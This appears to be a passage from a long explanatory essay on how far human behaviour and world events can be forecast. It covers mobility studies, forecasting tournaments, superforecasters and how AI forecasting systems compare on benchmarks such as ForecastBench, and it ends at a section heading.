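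That number is a ceiling on how accurately anyone could guess which mast a person will be near in the next hour, and nobody achieved it. The same study put a lower limit at 70%, according to *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016). Researchers disagree about how high the ceiling is. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reports an estimate of 81–85%, which considers only places a person could reach in time. But *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that entropy estimates from short records tend to be too high, which makes people seem less predictable than they are.

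A bigger problem is that people spend most hours where they spent the previous one. If someone spends 16 hours a day at home and eight at work (ignoring the commute), a forecaster who always says "the same place as an hour ago" will be right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92% of the time, but will miss every departure. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* found that the ceiling on predictability fell to about 71% when the method was applied to movement instead of staying put.

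Even a success rate of 93% leaves nearly 12 hours a week unpredicted, and those hours could include a job interview, an affair or a trip to hospital. A person's current location, like a cat's, helps with prediction for only a fairly short time. Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues (2012), in *Patterns, entropy, and predictability of human mobility and life*, found that patterns in phone data improved forecasts at least up to a few hours ahead.

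### Predicting choices and answers

Researchers can also use language models to predict individuals' choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, a language model they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

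Centaur gave an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean across experiments) to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. This is an improvement but still far from certainty, even though the tasks favoured prediction. The options were fixed, the experimenter had written down everything the person saw, and the model had access to the same person's earlier choices.

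Joon Sung Park and colleagues had more success predicting ordinary opinions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. On a long-running US social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 85% is 69% divided by 81%.

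Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added a good deal. People may also reveal more in their writing than they intend. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that language models could predict cognition and education from childhood essays, but it studied British people born in 1958, and today's pupils may differ.

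Park's simulations predicted what people would say about themselves, and most of those answers were already true on the day of the interview. The 85% figure is therefore no reason to expect similar accuracy in predicting whether the same person will be divorced in six years.

### When people copy one another

A society can be predictable even when individual lives are not. About 15% of the 5.9 million people in the Dutch registers had a child in the three years. If each person's outcome were independent of everyone else's, the total would be about 880,000, and chance would typically move it by only about 900, or 0.1%. The variation would be somewhat larger in practice because couples have children together. A forecaster could still predict the total almost perfectly without knowing which people would become parents.

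But people's outcomes are not independent. A recession or a change in housing costs affects many couples in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. People also copy one another.

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds tested the effect of copying in their Music Lab experiments. They published the results in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others was randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

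The worlds then produced different hits. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who could not see what others had chosen, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. Still, a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a world where visitors could see others' choices. When the researchers made popularity more visible by ranking the songs, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

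Music Lab let researchers watch the same market develop eight times, whereas ordinary forecasting records contain only one outcome per event, which can't reveal the best obtainable probability. The worlds differed only in which visitors arrived and when, so a forecaster could not have predicted which world would favour "Lockdown", however much they knew about the songs. After the first few hundred downloads, a forecaster could have done much better, because early leads tended to grow. But the market was small and artificial, and people have stronger reasons to think for themselves when choosing spouses or governments.

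### Forecasts that change what happens

The social scientist Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that publishing an election forecast does not necessarily make it wrong, even if voters react to it. For example, if a poll shows a candidate far ahead, some supporters may stay at home, and other voters may join the winning side.

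Let f be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and v(f) the share the candidate gets after voters have read it. The forecast is correct if v(f) = f. Suppose the candidate would get 60% if nobody published anything, but complacency costs votes as the forecast rises above 50%:

v(f) = 0.6 − 0.4(f − 0.5).

If a pollster publishes the private estimate of 60%, the candidate will get 56%. A published forecast of 57.1% will be correct, because the formula then gives the same figure for the result.

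Simon argues that such a number exists whenever voters' reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast produces only a tiny change in the vote. The vote share v can't be below 0 when f is 0 or above 1 when f is 1, so a continuous curve between those ends must meet the line v = f somewhere. To find that point, the pollster has to know the curve, and learning how voters react to forecasts may be harder than measuring how they intend to vote.

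The argument fails when the reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes, as it does for someone who always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces. If this person instead goes to a café with probability 1 − f, where f is the published probability that they will go, a forecast of 50% is correct and well calibrated. But it scores 0.25, and the café owner learns nothing from it.

People react to predictive models as well as to published forecasts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how, once an institution uses a measure to make decisions, people work to improve the measure instead of the thing it stood for. This is known as Campbell's law or Goodhart's law. For example, teachers teach to the test, and scientists split their results into more papers. A model trained on old test scores will then do worse on new ones, because the scores no longer measure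 the same thing.

### Playing against a forecaster

Sometimes people have a strong reason to be unpredictable. The simplest case is the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the first wants to predict the second's choice and the second wants to avoid being predicted.

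Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. If q is more than a half, the first player should always show heads, and will win with probability q. If q is less than a half, the first player should always show tails, and will win with probability 1 − q. The second player's best defence is to make q exactly a half. The first player then wins half the time whatever strategy they use, even if they are a superintelligence that knows everything about the second player's habits.

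The defence works only if the choices have no pattern, and people are bad at producing random sequences. They tend to switch too often. A player who switches 60% of the time may still show equal numbers of heads and tails, but an opponent who expects a switch every time will win 60% of the rounds. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that looked for such patterns, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people.

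A small gain in forecasting can therefore matter a lot in a contest. The opponent who expects a 60% chance of a switch improves their Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24, but wins three rounds for every two lost. A more capable forecaster might find subtler patterns that people can't notice in their own choices. A person who suspects this can remove the pattern by tossing a real coin and following it. This works only if they know that someone is trying to predict them and a random choice is acceptable. A goalkeeper can pick a side at random, but picking a career that way would leave someone much worse off.

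### From pets to people

People are in some respects easier to predict than pets. An owner has to infer a cat's intentions from its body language, but the Dutch researchers could ask people whether they planned to have a child, and the answer was more useful for prediction than most of the other information they had. People also leave records of their income, health and purchases. And they have built institutions, such as leases, school timetables and employment contracts, to make one another's behaviour more predictable. A superintelligence could read all of this and interview millions of people.

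In other respects people are harder to predict than pets. They can lie to an interviewer, keep a plan secret or decide by tossing a coin. They copy one another, so small accidents can determine which song or fashion spreads. They also invent things, which changes the base rates. A cat in 1926 probably spent its afternoons much as a cat does now, but a careful record of how people spent their evenings in 1926 would have been a poor guide to evenings with television, and a worse one to evenings with smartphones.

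The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that people cannot foresee the growth of their own knowledge, since anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. This applies less to a more intelligent mind, which might have made the discovery long before people did. But that mind would still have to predict which person would make the discovery, when, and what everyone else would do with it.

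Whether a person or a cat is harder to predict depends on how far ahead the prediction is. It is probably easier to predict what most people with jobs will be doing at three o'clock next Tuesday than what most cats will be doing. Ten years ahead, the cat is likely to be easier to predict if it is still alive, because it will want the same things and live wherever its owner chooses.

The studies of life outcomes don't test how much a far more intelligent forecaster could gain. The competitors were all human, and they were limited to the questions the surveys had asked years before. Better methods have brought small gains on the same data, but one well-chosen question about intentions brought a large gain. A more capable forecaster might do best by working out what to ask. For example, it might have asked nine-year-old Lola who got her ready for school, though it could not have asked Charles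 about the basement at that age.

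## Which human forecasters do best, and how far ahead?

Some forecasting tournaments have compared more intelligent forecasters with less intelligent ones, which none of the studies of pets or life outcomes did. The organisers gave entrants intelligence tests, then scored their forecasts on many questions about world events. The results are the most direct evidence on the second step of the hopeful argument, that people forecast better because they are more intelligent.

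### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early study and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. From the late 1980s he asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one, three or five years ahead. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields. In 1988, for example, he asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Tetlock compared their scores with those of simple rules, such as stating the base rate or assuming the current trend would continue, and with a formal statistical model.

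*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than random guessing and all of them did worse than simple algorithms. Overconfidence can easily make an expert score worse than chance. The formal model did best. Among the experts, "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ideas and doubted their own ability to predict.

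Tetlock's later summary of his study is milder. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had performed. The study did not find that experts were no better than "dart-tossing chimps", although specialists did struggle to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

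Nearly everyone in the study was highly educated, so it reveals little about the effect of intelligence. It does show that expert knowledge helped little on many questions, and that a rule with no intelligence could win by predicting the base rate.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won. IARPA set the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within two months.

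Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. The 199 questions were open for 109 days on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. The tournament used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half the published ones. The volunteers averaged 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for giving every possible answer the same probability.

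Mellers and colleagues then checked whether the best scores were just luck. Once 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 most accurate forecasters and the 100 least accurate, and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between them persisted for the rest of the two years and averaged more than half a standard deviation.

Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and had them work together in teams the following year. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected by chance. Working in elite teams probably helped them. But *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next across all forecasters. The best human forecasters therefore have a lasting skill,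 even in a field where some scholars had expected only luck.

### What went with accuracy

Before each season the volunteers took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The table shows the correlations Mellers and colleagues found between test scores and accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means that higher scores went with better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
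|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence (visual pattern puzzles) | 0.23 |
| All the intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Both political knowledge tests combined | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness towards opposing evidence | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

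More intelligent people did forecast better, then, but the relationship was weak. If somebody picks two of these forecasters at random, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more intelligent one will be the more accurate about 57% of the time. Picking the one who did better last year would be right about 73% of the time. (Both figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve.)

Updating had the strongest correlation with accuracy, partly because someone who returns to a question a month later has seen more news and has less time left to predict. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. Updating is still useful to anyone who needs a current forecast, but the correlation doesn't show that frequent updaters can predict further ahead.

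The researchers also fitted a structural model, which estimates direct and indirect effects on accuracy. In this model, intelligence improves accuracy both directly and by leading people to update their forecasts more often. The best weighted combination of intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.31. Adding training, teams, updating and time spent raised the correlation to 0.64.

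Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the personal qualities account for about 10% of the differences in accuracy and the full model for about 41%. Last year's score alone, with a correlation of 0.65, accounts for about as much as the full model, at 42%. The full model's correlation of 0.64 is somewhat inflated, because Mellers and colleagues calculated it on the data they used to fit the model. They note that it would be lower on new data.

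Practice seems to have reduced the advantage of intelligence. Scores on the pattern puzzles correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions, but only 0.10 on the last 50. Perhaps less intelligent forecasters caught up as they learned the task from the constant feedback. But answering more questions was not in itself associated with greater accuracy.

### A sample of clever people

These correlations may understate the importance of intelligence, because the volunteers were already unusually able. Entry required a degree and two hours of tests. The volunteers averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the pattern puzzles, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Kokotajlo credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that studying only clever forecasters may make intelligence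 look less important, just as studying only professional basketball players would make height look less important in basketball.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this restricted range. If r is the correlation in the sample, and intelligence varies u times as much in the whole population as it does in the sample, the corrected correlation is

ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.22, this gives 0.32 if the population's range is 1.5 times as wide as the volunteers', and 0.41 if it is twice as wide. Nobody has established the right value of u for these volunteers. The pattern test also has measurement error, and correcting for that alone would raise its correlation from 0.23 to about 0.29.

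The correction raises the correlation only because intelligence varies more in the population than among the volunteers. The formula assumes that each extra point of intelligence adds the same accuracy everywhere in the range, so the higher correlation does not mean that a point adds more accuracy than it seemed to. The tournament therefore offers no evidence that the gains grow or shrink among minds far more intelligent than any of the volunteers.

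Newer tests predict forecasting skill much better than the intelligence tests did. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is also affiliated, developed a one-hour test. They report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. The ability to use base rates and to revise a probability correctly given new evidence predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

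Part of that 75% comes from including real forecasting questions in the test. Each asks for five rising estimates of a future number, which together show how likely the person considers each range of values (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). An article in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, gives a lower total of just over 60%, and attributes about 40% to the cognitive tasks alone. One of these tasks checks whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10. The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so it may not measure what makes the best ones so good.

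A test that includes forecasting questions can't settle whether intelligence improves forecasting, because intelligence here means ability at other tasks. The cognitive tasks are better evidence, although some of them closely resemble parts of forecasting. They suggest that the relevant abilities matter more than the tournament's correlation of 0.22 implies, and that general intelligence is only one of those abilities.

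### Training, teams and averages

Training and teamwork also improved forecasts. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, so the differences in accuracy should reflect the training and the teams themselves. Researchers can't test intelligence this way, because they can't randomly assign it. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging and common biases. According to Kokotajlo, the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years, and teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

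The correlations allow a rough comparison with intelligence. If about half the volunteers received training, its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about a third of a standard deviation. One would expect the same difference between two volunteers about one and a half standard deviations apart in intelligence. By the same calculation, working in a team made as much difference as nearly three standard deviations of intelligence. These gaps in intelligence are measured in standard deviations among the volunteers, and would be smaller in standard deviations of the whole population.

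Gains from different sources also add up. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that ordinary teams were about 10% better than the crowd's average, prediction markets were about 20% better than those teams, and teams of superforecasters were 15% to 30% better than the markets. If each figure is a reduction in the Brier score, as Kokotajlo thinks, teams of superforecasters had Brier scores 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's. The Good Judgment Project also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts could use classified information.

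The project's official forecasts came from a formula that combined the volunteers' answers. It gave more weight to people who had done well before and had updated often, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense if forecasters hold different information. Suppose the base rate is 50%, and two people each find a separate clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both clues would square the odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both people found the same clue, 70% is already correct and the adjustment makes the forecast worse. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought the adjustment's success in the tournament was a fluke.

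### Less random error

Averaging also helps when everyone has the same information, because people are inconsistent. The same person may say 60% on Monday and 75% on Friday with no news in between. This random error is called noise. If the best probability is p, and a forecaster's probabilities average p with a standard deviation of s, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + s². Averaging n such forecasters with independent errors lowers the expected score to p(1 − p) + s²/n.

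Suppose the best obtainable probability is 70% and s is 0.2. A lone forecaster has an expected score of 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. The average of four forecasters has an expected score of 0.22, and the average of 25 about 0.212, close to a perfect forecaster's 0.21. The score improves even though nobody in the group has become more intelligent or learned anything new. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares. If all 25 forecasters were too high by 0.1, that error would still add 0.01 to the expected score of their average.

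Ville Satopää and colleagues used this idea in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to explain why some of the tournament's forecasters did better than others. Their statistical model separates three ways forecasts can differ. Bias makes probabilities too high or too low on average, information makes them higher for events that happen than for events that don't, and noise makes them vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They found that reducing noise consistently contributed to the gains from training, teams and grouping the best forecasters together.

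Superforecasters do better than ordinary forecasters partly because they are more consistent. A very simple program is perfectly consistent, which may help to explain why simple rules beat Tetlock's experts. The gains already achieved are also a doubtful guide to future ones, because once a forecaster has removed the noise from their judgments, further improvement has to come from less bias or more information.

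### Forecasting with an AI assistant

People can also ask an AI system for help. In an early trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some had an assistant, built on a version of GPT-4, that followed superforecasters' methods. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either stronger assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

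The trial had only six questions, and unusual results on one of them affected the comparison. Even the deliberately bad adviser helped, so some of the benefit may have come from giving people any second opinion to weigh against their own. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have improved greatly since. Whether a person still adds anything to a current system's forecast depends on how well the system forecasts alone.

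### How accuracy falls over months

According to *Superforecasting*, superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate across the tournament's four years than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. In a later seminar, Tetlock described an analysis in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't about as well at 400 days as ordinary people did at 80, though Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

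On these questions, the best people could see three to five times as far ahead as ordinary volunteers. A still better forecaster would not necessarily triple the distance again. In a chaotic system, each equal improvement in measurement adds the same number of days to the forecasting horizon rather than multiplying it, and nobody knows which pattern politics follows. Kokotajlo warns that the ratio would differ for other subjects, since information about today's weather loses its value in days while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

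The evidence on forecasts that look further ahead than the tournament did is older and less clear. Tetlock and Gardner write that in the 2005 study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead, and that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock emphasises that the study presented no evidence that forecasting is futile beyond five years; hardly anyone had scored such forecasts.

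### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had collected a few longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his main study, and by 2022 he could score them. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen two subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The first was whether each of about 20 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second, asked only in 1997, was whether any of 40 possible border changes or secessions would happen.

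Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did so in 1997. They gave each country about a minute's thought and had to round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, and 65% of all the answers were zero. These are average Brier scores over the three periods:

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists were clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons, and their advantage didn't come from giving more warnings. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists had no advantage on borders. Scores on both subjects worsened the further ahead people forecast, by roughly 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders.

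Border forecasts still contained some information at 25 years. They scored about 0.15, better than the 0.17 someone would have scored by knowing in advance that 9 of the 40 possible changes would happen and giving each a probability of 9 in 40. The prediction horizon for these questions was therefore more than 25 years away. But forecasters could do well simply by knowing that some places were much more stable than others. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody needed to be a genius to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons.

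A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew the further ahead they forecast. It measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. At 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. Heninger argued that ability matters most at middle horizons. If so, 25 years may still be a middle horizon for a subject that changes this slowly.

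However, the specialists' success depends on very few events. The statistical tests used 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The fifteen specialists may have been particularly well informed about those three countries.

Long-range forecasters also have to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

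1 − (1 − f)^T.

A forecaster who gives 20% for the next five years should therefore give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, unless they expect the risk to change. A 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century. The forecasters' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, but most raised their probabilities too slowly as the period lengthened.

In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over their 10-year and 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.73 for the others (lower is better). We can't tell from a single 25-year period which group was closer to the true probability.

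### The persuasion tournament after three years

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about dangers to humanity over periods ranging from a couple of years to the end of the century. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

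By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

They did worst at predicting the progress of AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three sets of test questions and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

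| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who expects AI to improve slowly will be wrong about all four of these results, so they shouldn't be counted as independent failures. Still, a superforecaster's skill with base rates is less helpful when the rates are changing fast. The experts knew more about the subject but were also too cautious. Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

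Although many of the world's best forecasters took part, individuals also failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, and continue the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat continuing the trend. Simple rules had also been hard to beat in Tetlock's study of experts twenty years earlier.

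The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it has not. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their worry about catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Why there is so little long-range evidence

Many old predictions can't be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* says that past forecasters often used wording too vague to judge later. Even a precise forecast may be uncheckable if the information is secret or nobody kept a record, and Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may stop measuring something before the forecast falls due. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from for reasons like these.

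Modern tournaments avoid vague wording, but scoring still has to wait for the answers. The article in *Telling the Future* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently good forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project could ask that many in nine months. A forecaster who specialised in 25-year questions would wait half a career for the first results and have little time left to use what they had learned. If 100 such questions were asked at once, the forecaster could eventually be scored, but a single war or invention could decide many of the answers.

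The next large group of forecasts from the persuasion tournament is due to be scored in 2030. The scores should show whether the people who forecast best over three years also forecast best over eight.

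## Do more capable AI systems forecast better?

Tournament organisers could train volunteers or put them in teams, but couldn't make anybody more intelligent. With AI, they can approximate that by giving a weaker model and a stronger one the same question, news and instructions. Most AI forecasters now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### From a question to a probability

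The forecasting website Metaculus runs some of the simplest AI forecasters. Each bot gives a model a question, some background, the exact rules for deciding the answer and a summary of recent news from a search service. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no before it gives a probability. The bot does all this five times and submits an aggregate of the five probabilities.

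Other developers build a more elaborate scaffold, the program around an AI model that organises its searches, tools, repeated forecasts and final answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the one built by the company Cassi AI:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
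2. It retrieves recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Some developers then correct the system's calibration. Suppose events that a system rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time. A common remedy is to raise the odds to a fixed power. A power of 0.63 turns odds of 9 to 1 (90%) into 4 to 1 (80%), and a forecast of 70% into 63%. Metaculus's bot makers disagree about whether such corrections help.

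In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They may all have relied on similar reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

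### Why testing takes so long

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but an AI model may have read the answers during training. Even if its training data end before the event, a search can return a page that has been updated since. If a system that would otherwise score 0.20 finds the answer to one question in ten, its score improves to 0.18 (lower is better), and its developers may wrongly attribute the gain to their new scaffold.

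Developers still find such tests useful. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they can give a system a snapshot of past data, see what it predicts, wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. People can't practise this way on a past election, for example, because they can't forget the result.

Testing AI systems on questions about the future prevents leaked answers from inflating their scores, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes. They therefore favour questions that resolve within weeks or months, and even by then the developers may have moved to a newer model. A fair comparison with people also requires good human forecasters to answer the same questions at the same time.

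### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made up of yes-or-no forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test and keeps adding new questions. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often call for judgement about one-off events.

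On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data and code, explains how the scoring works. It subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions, using the price on the day forecasts are due. This compensates for difficulty, since a hard question usually hurts the market's score too. The result goes into an index on which higher is better:

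index = 100 × (1 − √(B − M + C)).

Here B is the forecaster's Brier score, M is the market's score on that forecaster's questions, and C is the market's average score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions resolved by August 2026, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

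*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. Nine months later the institute announced that AI had probably matched them on ForecastBench. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out a real difference in accuracy.

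Cassi's system also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters by May, and 17 entries ranked above them in the preliminary results by July. Models have a natural advantage on dataset questions because answering them mostly involves looking up data and calculating base rates.

The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It cautioned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

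### Different questions, different years

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, rejects the comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch reports that the institute confirmed that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. He has invited AI companies to a contest with the same questions, information and deadlines, but none has accepted so far. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the trademark on the word. It is also building its own AI forecasting tools.

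Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In the Good Judgment Project, working in teams made people considerably more accurate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. Both points are reasonable, because the superforecasters' median is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster but less accurate than a team of them working as they normally do.

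The difference in questions could matter even after the adjustment for difficulty. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50%, so a forecaster who got many such questions would have an advantage. But reweighting the questions to correct for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. Reweighting can't correct for changes in the markets themselves, which may have become harder or easier to beat since 2024.

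Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small. Its Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, while theirs was 0.0173 better, and the uncertainty in each figure is several times larger than the difference between them.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

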